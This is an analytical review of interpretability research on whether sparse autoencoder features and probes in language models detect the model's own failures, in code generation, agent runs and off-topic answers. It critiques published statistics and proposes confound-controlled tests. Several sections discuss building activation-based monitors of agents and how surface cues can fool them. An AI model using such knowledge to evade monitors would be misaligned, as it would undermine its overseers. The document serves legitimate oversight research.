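A *t* above 5 is not the overwhelming evidence here that it would normally be, because these are the largest values among a great many features and are inflated by chance. The formula can also inflate *t*, because Tahimic and Cheng compute the averages and spreads only over problems on which a feature fires, but count all problems in *N*. For a feature that fires on one problem in 25, this makes *t* five times too large. The scores can be used to rank features, though with a bias towards rare ones, but they don't show that a feature is related to the outcome.

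A separation score of 0.221 means that the feature's firing rate was about 22 percentage points higher on solved problems than on failed ones, so it only partly separates the two groups.

On problems not used to select them, both forecasting features had an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. The activations probably contain much more information about correctness than these features capture. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reached 0.881 with a linear probe at the same point in the prompt, but it used a newer model and problems that ranged from easy to hard, and prompt length alone gave 0.657.

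### What an F1 score of 0.821 is worth

The AUROCs were similar, but the F1 score was 0.821 for the failure feature and 0.504 for the success feature. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the failure feature to flag solutions for developers to review.

The difference disappears once one allows for how often the model fails. If a share *q* of solutions is incorrect, always answering "incorrect" has precision *q* and recall 1, so its F1 score is

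$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times q \times 1}{q + 1} = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Gemma-2-2b solved 29.9% of the problems, so *q* is 0.701 and always answering "incorrect" scores 0.824. The failure feature scores slightly lower. Always answering "correct" scores 0.460, and the success feature scores higher than that.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "incorrect" | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
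| Failure feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always answer "correct" | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |
| Success feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |

The paper's percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model failed 272 and solved 116. On those counts, the failure feature flagged 381 problems, including 113 of the 116 that the model solved, so a developer who followed it would review almost everything. The model failed four of the seven problems that the feature did not flag.

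The success feature works better as an alarm if a developer reviews the solutions for which it does *not* predict success. Of these 123 solutions, 103 (84%) are wrong, compared with 70% of all solutions. This alarm misses most of the failures and has an F1 score of only 0.52, but it is still more useful than the failure feature's alarm, which provides little information.

The failure feature still contains some information, since its AUROC is above 0.5. The problem is the threshold. When 70% of solutions are wrong and the feature is weak, the threshold with the best F1 score flags nearly every solution. Tahimic and Cheng set their thresholds on a separate tenth of the problems but don't specify the criterion. If they used F1, it's not surprising that the feature flagged so many solutions.

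The study therefore doesn't show that models represent errors better than correctness. If a model solved 90% of the problems, always answering "correct" would score 0.95 and always answering "incorrect" would score 0.18. Two equally weak features would then make models seem to represent correctness well and errors badly.

Tahimic and Cheng also found that the failure feature's F1 score rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. They attribute this to anomalies remaining detectable however random the sampling is. But they read the feature before the model samples its first token, so the temperature can change only the outcomes, not the feature's strength. More random sampling produces more broken programs, and if about 97% of the solutions fail, always answering "incorrect" scores about 0.986. They don't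 give the failure rate at 1.4, but a rising failure rate would also explain why the success feature's score fell.

The same check applies to whether the failure feature still works after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Using dictionaries from the base model, the feature scored 0.772 in the tuned model, which Tahimic and Cheng take as evidence that the mechanism survives. But the tuned model solved 38.4% of the problems, so always predicting failure would score 0.762, only 0.01 lower. The feature's score fell from its base-model level mostly in line with the failure rate.

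### Steering fixes few solutions and breaks more

To test for causal effects, Tahimic and Cheng multiplied the direction of the feature for correct code by 29 and added it to the residual stream. This multiplier had fixed the most solutions on separate problems. The steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the right ones. One solution it fixed was supposed to count how often each character occurs in a string. The original code returned zero for every character, and with steering the model wrote a loop that counted them.

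With 272 wrong and 116 right solutions, the percentages correspond to 11 fixed and 17 broken. Overall, steering lowers the number of solved problems from 116 to 110. The gains and losses balance when

$$0.0404\,q = 0.1466\,(1 - q)$$

which gives *q* = 0.784. Steering every solution pays off only for a model that fails more than 78% of the time, assuming that the two rates stay the same.

Tahimic and Cheng recommend steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. With their threshold this would change almost nothing, because the feature flags 98% of the problems. Of the flagged solutions, 70.3% are wrong, which is still below the 78.4% at which steering would fix as many solutions as it breaks. The success feature would be a better guide. Steering only on the 123 problems for which it doesn't predict success would fix about four solutions and break about three, if the rates of fixing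 and breaking stayed the same. This is probably optimistic, since these problems may also be the hardest to fix.

The corrections are statistically significant compared with the unsteered model, but that is a very weak baseline. At temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time, so without steering it cannot correct any of its errors.

Steering towards incorrect code failed. At ten times the strength used for correct code, the model filled its answer with the digit 8, and the tokens that the feature promotes are mostly variants of "eight". The feature therefore appears to represent a number, even though it fired on a larger share of failed problems than solved ones, by 20 percentage points.

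Other methods can avoid the trade-off between fixing and breaking code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) steered attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, in Llama-3.1-8B for security and correctness at the same time. They report 26.9% fewer vulnerabilities and a 7.5% improvement in functional correctness.

### What breaks when the model loses the direction

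Tahimic and Cheng's largest effect came from removing the correct-code direction from the model's weights. They changed every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, a unit-length row vector. After this change, the model can't write anything along *d* at any layer. The change broke 83.6% of the correct solutions (97 of 116), whereas removing the direction of a control feature that fired equally on solved and failed problems broke 19.0% (22 of 116).

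They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code, but the broken solutions suggest that the model needs it to write any code, correct or incorrect. With the direction removed, the model mostly wrote comments or nothing at all where it had previously written a working function. The feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment signs, and Python programs depend on indentation. Removing a direction that the model needs for laying out any program would break correct solutions as thoroughly as removing one specific to correctness. A better control would be another layer 16 feature that fires on Python code in general, since the one they used comes from layer 1.

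The control also shows that small changes can easily affect whether borderline solutions are correct. Removing the control direction fixed 5.5% of the wrong solutions, more than steering towards correct code did. Removing the direction for incorrect code fixed only 2.2%.

Tahimic and Cheng also found that steering towards correct code raised the share of attention that the last prompt token gave to the tests by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.7 points. The share for the problem description fell in both cases. They infer that prompts should put examples of tests ahead of long descriptions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it by changing the prompts, and the 12.7-point drop comes from a model that steering had reduced to repeating a digit.

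### Larger models and more languages

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) extended the work on reading code to larger models by training new dictionaries on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added a third term to the usual loss to penalize the SAE when a classifier can't tell vulnerable code from safe code by its features. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which avoids the base-rate problem because it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing or a constant answer.

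On BigVul, a set of C and C++ functions, their best score was 0.79, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for SAEs trained without labels. On PrimeVul, another set of C and C++ functions, their best score was 0.24, compared with 0.17 to 0.18. On PreciseBugs, which has programs in 13 languages and a test set containing only code from after January 2023, it was 0.12, compared with 0.06 to 0.07. About a quarter of the PreciseBugs programs that the best system flagged were vulnerable, compared with about a fifth of all programs in the test set.

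Shan and colleagues' data falls well short of supporting their conclusion that their method learns universal features of defects instead of the syntax of particular languages. The test set has six programs in Kotlin, six in Swift, twelve in Rust and none in Objective-C, and the authors advise caution about the smallest groups. The training data included all 13 languages, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a new one. The classifier needed about 220 features to reach 95% of its best performance, and there is no sign that any single feature detects defects across languages. Because the labels shaped the dictionary, its features may reflect the labels more than concepts the language model already had.

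Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, suggest why single functions are so hard to classify. They studied the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters, without an SAE, on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C programs. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a vulnerability direction. In new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction 87 to 88% of the time, but a linear probe given one program at a time had an AUROC of at most 0.648.

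Both can be true if, for example, one program scores 5.2 along the direction with its flaw and 5.0 without it, while another scores 2.2 and 2.0. The flawed version scores higher in both pairs, but no threshold separates flawed programs from repaired ones, because the two programs' scores differ far more than a flaw changes either score. A monitor that reads new code has no repaired version to compare it with.

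The direction also transfers between kinds of flaw. When Melo and colleagues computed it from memory errors such as buffer overflows, it correctly ranked 83.9% of the pairs with information leaks. The models may represent unsafe code in general, or the direction could reflect something as simple as the presence of an added safety check. The simpler explanation is plausible because the direction is already in place at layer 3 and stays nearly identical through layer 23.

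Comparing a program with its own repaired version may also be a different task from judging what a model writes. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, made single small changes to correct Python programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the changed programs that failed their tests. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a direction computed from these pairs identified the correct program in 83.3% of new pairs. When used to pick the one correct solution among four candidates for tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of exercises that use software libraries, the same direction succeeded 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction computed from the models' own failed attempts at other BigCodeBench tasks succeeded 56.7% of the time.

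The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, at 47.6% against 52.8%, so the result depends on the benchmark. Even so, features for bugs in edited code, like those in the Java study, may not detect when a model's own solution is wrong.

Gemma-2-2b is weak at programming by current standards, and the features that forecast whether code is correct might look quite different in a model that solves most of the problems it is given. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides open dictionaries for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so researchers can now repeat Tahimic and Cheng's experiment on newer models.

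## How can a general failure feature be told from one that only accompanies failure?

The Java and Python studies looked for features whose activity differs between good and bad code. This kind of search also finds features that merely tend to accompany failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give a clear example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They found a feature that seemed to explain a model's failures, wrote down the explanation, and then ran checks, which the explanation did not pass.

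### A failure feature for "cryptographic keys"

GPT-2 Small was tested on a name-completion task. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the keys to", and the right answer is "Anna". The 300 prompts varied in their names, place, wording and object, which was one of eight things such as a drink, a book or the keys. GPT-2 Small gave the right name on 239 of them (79.7%).

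For each prompt, they averaged the strength of each of the 24,576 features in a public layer 8 SAE over the last three tokens. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average strength on failed and successful prompts, divided by the typical spread within each group. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The top feature, number 17,491, was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". It had a *d* of 2.93, averaging 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

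That suggested GPT-2 might confuse house keys with encryption keys and lose track of who receives them. The feature did fire on prompts that say "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

But the feature predicts failure no better than the word does. It fired on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, which is exactly how the 45 "keys" prompts divide. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" has an AUROC of

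$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}\right) = 0.838$$

and the feature's AUROC was 0.839.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ablated the feature at every token of the "keys" prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the feature alone caused the failures, but GPT-2 could have gone wrong before layer 8, or other features could carry the same information. The failures may not even involve a confusion about meaning. Any first word other than the right name counted as a failure, so a natural continuation like "gave the keys to the driver" would have counted too.

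A linear probe on the 768 values of the raw activation reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for a classifier that used the 100 SAE features with the largest *d*. The SAE made it possible to name the signal but did not improve the prediction.

Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave failure rates between 75.0% and 93.3% on "keys" prompts, but feature 17,491 ranked first with only one seed. The seed determined the sample of prompts, while GPT-2 and the SAE stayed the same. The change at the top was small, since the features that replaced 17,491 had ranked second, third and fifth in the original analysis, with nearly the same *d*. Several features probably respond to the same prompts, with small differences between samples determining which ranks first. Still, a researcher who reported only the top feature could have reached a different conclusion from a different sample.

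On the full set, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. Without the "keys" prompts, only five did, and the largest *d* was about 1.40. Most of the apparent failure features seem to have depended on the word "keys", although with only 19 failures left, the smaller analysis could easily have missed real differences.

### The same problem in agents

Suppose that a coding agent makes 100 attempts, with these results:

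| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Error message appeared | 40 | 10 |
| No error message | 10 | 40 |

A feature fires whenever an error message appears and at no other time. To find its AUROC, compare each of the 50 failed runs with each of the 50 successful ones, which makes 2,500 pairs. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, only the failed run has a message, so the feature ranks the pair correctly. In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, only the successful run has one. The other 800 pairs are ties, which count half:

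$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1600 + 400}{2500} = 0.80$$

Among the 50 runs with a message, however, the feature always fires, so it cannot separate the 40 failures from the 10 successes. Its AUROC is 0.50 in this group and also 0.50 among the runs without a message. The feature would make a decent alarm, but so would a text search for the message. The score of 0.80 is therefore not evidence that the model represents failure.

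Task difficulty can produce the same pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate (0.1 or 0.9) has an AUROC of 0.900 across all 20 runs but exactly 0.500 within each task.

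In the full datasets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this kind of predictor scored up to 0.945 overall but stayed at chance within tasks, because more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the overall score compare runs of different tasks or different agents. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The signal from probes on the agents' activations was also weak early in the run but grew later. They estimate that a monitor needs to score about 0.84 to 0.93 on this same-task, same-agent comparison for stopping runs early to be worthwhile.

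A feature with a high overall score might therefore represent only task difficulty. The "keys" feature, for example, picked out a kind of prompt on which GPT-2 nearly always failed.

### How well surface signs predict failure

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from agents' trajectories, without looking inside any model. They reduced each trajectory to a sequence of steps such as searching, editing and submitting, and recorded how often the agent took each kind of step, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred. Classifiers trained on this information had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.94 on held-out runs from nine datasets. These scores pool different tasks, so they may partly come from detecting hard tasks.

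In 2,000 coding runs from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, predictions of success had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.659 using length alone. The strongest predictor was whether the agent reached the step where it submits its work (weight +0.292 towards success). Editing errors predicted failure. In a second coding dataset, SWE-smith, the error rate in the file editor was 0.31 in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones.

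A feature that follows any of these signs would look like a failure or success feature. A feature for submitting would be among the best at separating the two, but it would miss an important kind of failure, in which the agent submits a solution that doesn't work. Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two groups, and 56% fell into a group of short runs, nearly all of which ended with a submission. More than half of the failures would therefore activate this "success" feature.

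Some behaviours that accompany failure in one domain accompany success in another. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to an earlier kind of step 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 times for successful runs. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs did so more often than failed ones (9.9 times compared with 6.4), perhaps because finding the right page takes some exploration. A feature that tracks these returns would predict failure in one dataset and success in the other.

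Run length is also an unreliable sign of failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites work by Mehtiyev and Assunção on 9,374 trajectories, in which the link between length and failure reversed after they controlled for task difficulty. As Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the result, failed runs are longer than successful ones within a single agent's runs, but often shorter when different agents attempt the same task.

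The record of a run can also contain its outcome label. In GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of phone tasks, the last step of every run is the label itself, either "COMPLETE" or "INCOMPLETE". A classifier gets an AUROC of 1.000, and a feature for the word "incomplete" would too.

### A cross-domain test

A general failure feature should still indicate failure in environments where the surface signs differ. One could choose a feature using coding tasks, then test it on web browsing and customer service, with agents that attempt each task many times.

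The feature has to stay frozen, as in any fair transfer test, and a short calculation shows how far luck could otherwise carry it. With 50 failed and 50 successful runs, the AUROC of a meaningless feature has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 50 + 1}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} \approx 0.058$$

If 16,384 such features were independent and active on most runs, the best one would typically have an AUROC of 0.73, about four standard deviations above 0.5. In a new environment, its AUROC would fall back to about 0.5.

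The researcher should also decide in advance whether high strength means failure or success, and how to combine strengths across a run. The combining rule can itself make scores depend on run length. If the score is the feature's highest strength anywhere in the run, even a noisy feature will tend to score higher on longer runs, because it has more chances to reach a high value.

#### Matching the runs

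In the new environments, the researcher compares failed and successful attempts by the same agent at the same task. To remove the surface signs, the researcher cuts both records off after the same number of steps, before any submission, and chooses pairs with the same number of visible errors. In the error-message example, this would lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.50.

Matching excludes a lot of data. In the five datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, only 22% to 41% of agent-task combinations had both a failure and a success. One dataset contains 6,834 runs but only 1,000 pairs of a failed and a successful run by the same agent on the same task, before any matching on length or errors.

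Matching can also remove real evidence. An agent that recognizes it is failing may try again, which makes the run longer, so the extra length is partly caused by the recognition the feature is supposed to represent. It therefore makes sense to report scores both with and without matching. A feature that scores well only without matching may still represent failure, but the experiment can't show that it does.

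#### Looking for counterexamples

Matching can control only for the signs that a researcher thinks of. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested "reasoning" features more thoroughly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They had selected features that were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text.

Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text noticeably raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the top 100 features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each remaining feature responds to and write counterexamples. The counterexamples were texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that hardly activated it. They analyzed 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

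This standard is very demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples to each feature, so a feature that is right most of the time could easily fail. Gemini also judged the final results. For failure features, reporting how often a feature is wrong on each kind of counterexample would be more informative.

One could test the feature on successful runs that contain signs of failure, such as a run with the word "Traceback" inserted into its record, or one in which a coding agent deliberately runs a test that it expects to fail. One could also test it on failures without any error message, such as a customer-service agent politely booking the wrong flight.

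Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick up surface signs. They model an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything else about the reasoning. This second part varies from text to text and is spread over *k* − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. In the ideal case where the dictionary contains exactly these *k* directions, the L1 penalty lowers every strength by *λ*/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The share of the squared length of *bg* that survives is then at most

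$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose that *a* = *b* = 1, *λ* = 0.4 and there are 100 other directions. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. The variable part starts out as large as the cue, but its typical strength along each direction is only 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.2. Here *u* = 2, so at most 5.4% of the variable part remains.

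An SAE could learn a feature for error messages rather than for failure, because error messages are fairly constant and failures take many forms. This assumes that the model has no single direction for failure. If it represents "this is going badly" along one direction in every environment, an SAE could learn that direction as easily as it learns one for error messages.

#### What to compare the feature with

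Surface signs of failure can transfer to a new environment, so transfer alone does not show that a feature represents failure. Cho and colleagues' classifier, trained on SWE-smith, had an AUROC of 0.715 on SWE-agent and 0.681 on SWE-smith itself. A failure feature should beat a classifier of this kind trained on the same runs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts a model's success from its activations before it answers, includes an even simpler baseline, a probe that uses only the number of words in the prompt.

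A linear probe on the raw activations is another important comparison. It should use the same coding runs for training, then stay frozen like the feature. The researcher should also test random features that fire about as often as the chosen one, to see what scores are possible by chance. The results could then look like this:

| Result in the new environments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature scores well, but falls to about 0.5 after matching | It follows length, visible errors or task difficulty |
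| After matching, the feature is no better than random features, but the probe is | The model has a general failure signal, but no single feature captures it |
| After matching, neither the feature nor the probe is better than chance | The signal found in coding does not carry over |
| After matching, the feature clearly beats random features | It may be a general failure feature |

### How reliable are SAEs?

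A feature can also fail the test because the dictionary is poor. Splitting could produce separate features for failed tests and rejected payments instead of one general failure feature, and absorption could keep a general feature from activating in those cases. The probe in the test above helps with both problems because it can combine information from the whole activation.

#### Different training runs give different features

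Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

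Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate of recurrence than Paulo and Belrose did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring if another dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. Both the model and the dictionary size differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so it isn't clear which accounts for the higher figure.

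The features that almost never recurred tended to respond to superficial things. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable features. Removing the unstable features also had much less effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire. So if a proposed failure feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE, that's a reason to suspect it was responding to something superficial.

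Instability doesn't rule out a general failure feature, though. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, which suggests that the SAEs had found the same structure and divided it differently. If failure occupies several dimensions, each training run could produce different directions within them. Researchers could then look for a stable group of features instead of a single stable feature.

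#### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stay frozen at random values. Classifiers using five features scored only 3% to 8% lower with the partly frozen SAEs. So a few features that together predict failure are weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything about failure, since a partly random SAE might have predicted it nearly as well.

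Better SAEs might help, but it is hard to tell which ones are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and recommends against using two of them. Unfortunately, these two are the closest to what a failure study needs:

- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, for instance where all the doctors are men. It then measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when one ablates the features for the irrelevant attribute.
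- *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether ablating the features for one category harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others.

With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Targeted probe perturbation was also noisy. With 50 features ablated, the standard deviation across repeated tests of the same SAE was 23% of the average score.

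The most reliable measure tests how well a few features can classify text on 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeated tests, but Chanin found that it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. Because it measures prediction, a "keys" feature would also score well for predicting GPT-2's failures.

#### Probes predict at least as well

An SAE can't add information about failure, because the raw activations already contain everything the encoder receives. It can only make that information easier to use, which a probe trained on labelled runs often doesn't require. Some studies report that SAE features classify text better than raw activations, but Lamsiyah and colleagues show how much this depends on the comparison. In work by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that combined information from many tokens seemed better than raw-activation probes, but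 the advantage disappeared once the raw-activation probes could also learn to combine tokens. This matters a great deal for agents, whose trajectories may run to many thousands of tokens. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same tokens and an equally good way of combining them.

Defenders of SAEs reply that prediction is the wrong test. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and accepts that they may be less effective when the concept is known in advance. It argues that the negative results all come from tasks with known concepts, while the recent successes come from discovering new ones. If a developer already has labelled failures and wants to detect more of them, a probe may well be the better tool. But a developer who is still trying to find out how an agent fails doesn't yet have the labels to train a probe, and an SAE can suggest possible kinds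 of failure.

The GPT-2 audit partly supports this reply. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi hadn't designed their prompts to test the word "keys", and previous work had treated the eight objects as interchangeable. A probe with an AUROC of 0.929 would have shown that GPT-2's failures were predictable, but not that most of them involved the same object. They found this almost immediately with the SAE. A table of failure rates by object would also have shown it, but someone would have had to think of making one, and a long agent run has far more things to tabulate.

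## Do features track a model's own mistakes outside code?

A mistake in an explanation or an essay doesn't cause a crash or fail a test, so researchers need another way to know when a model has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused mistakes by steering models off topic in the middle of an answer. They found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sometimes stopped and corrected itself. Other researchers studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and often interrupt themselves with the word "wait".

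### Going off topic and coming back

McKenzie and colleagues asked a model for 38 everyday explanations, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. While the model wrote, they added the direction of an unrelated feature to its residual stream at every token. They set the strength separately for each feature so that Claude 4.5 Haiku, the judge, would give first attempts an average score of about 30 out of 100. Much weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering produced gibberish.

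In one example, researchers asked a model how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

The judge counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly started over. Of 4,877 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained more than one attempt, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The smaller models may also recover without explicitly starting over, which this measure would miss.

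To find features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues took one unsteered answer to each question and shuffled the answers so that none followed its own question. They then used a search tool from the interpretability company Goodfire to pick out 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. The mismatched answers were good answers to other questions, so this search targets features that respond when an answer doesn't fit its question. It would not necessarily find features for false statements or bad arithmetic.

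In 146 answers that the model successfully corrected, the average strength of these features was 0.0119 during the off-topic stretch, 4.4 times the 0.0027 in answers that were right on the first attempt. It fell to 0.0058 after the correction. These numbers don't show that the features predict a correction, because the comparison answers never went off topic. Testing that would require comparing the corrected answers with off-topic answers that the model never corrected.

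The ablation experiment is better evidence that the features matter:

| Condition | Answers with more than one attempt | Answers improved by restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 chosen features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random features fired about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. First attempts scored nearly the same in all three conditions, so ablating the chosen features didn't reduce restarts by making first attempts better. But the model still restarted about three quarters as often with the chosen features ablated, so restarting doesn't depend on them alone.

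McKenzie and colleagues had used the same 38 questions to find the features and to test them, so they also tried 20 new questions on subjects such as history and physics. Ablation lowered the share of answers with a restart from 9.6% to 5.9% (from 23 answers to 14), which could be chance.

### Why they are not "off-topic detectors"

McKenzie and colleagues originally called the 26 features off-topic detectors but dropped the name after feedback from reviewers. One reason is that, on average, 18 of the features were more active on mismatched answers, some only slightly, while eight were more active on matched ones. The automatic labels, which are often unreliable, also give little support for the name. The two features most skewed toward mismatched answers have labels about technical definitions and the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. A feature labeled as expressing dismay or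 realizing a mistake was about equally active on both kinds of answer.

In the ablations on the new questions, removing only the 18 features that favoured mismatched answers lowered the restart rate from 9.6% to 5.4%, and removing only the other eight lowered it to 4.6%. If the features worked simply by detecting off-topic text, removing those eight should not have reduced restarts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that they may inhibit or gate other features, but the numbers are too small to conclude much about how the two groups differ.

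### Reading the text or monitoring oneself

A model that restarts may have detected the interference with its activations, or it may only have read what it wrote. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues began the model's replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers, then let the model continue without steering.

Without steering, the model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the inserted text. With steering and no inserted text, it corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions. This rate is below the original 7.4% because the experiment required long off-topic answers, which excluded questions on which the model corrected itself early. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

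Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to monitor its own activations to do so. The 26 features could be responding to errors in the text the model reads, whether or not the model wrote it. Presenting the same text as somebody else's answer would help show whether authorship matters.

McKenzie and colleagues think something more may keep the model on topic after it restarts. They compared 447 successful corrections with steered continuations of on-topic text of the same length that the model had written without steering. The natural corrections scored 54.5 for relevance and the continuations 30.4, while steered answers with no such text to build on scored 8.7. Some of the gap between 54.5 and 30.4 probably comes from selection, because only the natural corrections were chosen for having worked.

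There is other evidence that some models use more than the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text. A LessWrong post with the same title gives an example in which researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers also added a "bread" direction to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. This shows that a model can check whether an output was intended, which is different from checking whether it is correct.

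### Features just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary shared between two models, in this case the reasoning model and its base version. Each feature has one strength, computed from both models' activations on the same text:

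$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{A} \cdot a^{A} + w_i^{B} \cdot a^{B} + b_i)$$

Here $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the two activations, $w_i^A$ and $w_i^B$ are the feature's encoder directions for the two models, and $b_i$ is an offset. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation from these shared strengths, using separate decoder directions for each model. If a feature's decoder direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to the model where it is long.

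Troitskii and colleagues estimated how much ablating each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features would change the probability that the next word is "wait". They used 620 pieces of reasoning that stop just before that word. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. The features that raised it fired mainly on "wait" and "but", while those that lowered it fired in more varied places, such as on a final answer.

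They then steered with all 100 features, at ten strengths each, while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Different features made the model:

- return to its initial approach or start again
- bring up unrelated knowledge, such as a half-remembered news story
- express uncertainty, often by repeating "I don't know"
- finish its reasoning, or keep trying when steered in the opposite direction.

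Many features that promote "wait" just made the model repeat the word. All these examples come from one prompt and very strong steering. At the highest strength, the added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation.

The model did not become more accurate when it reconsidered more often. Troitskii and colleagues steered with four of the features on 100 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The typical answer became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy was 81% without steering, compared with 84%, 81% and 79% with three of the features and 61% with the fourth.

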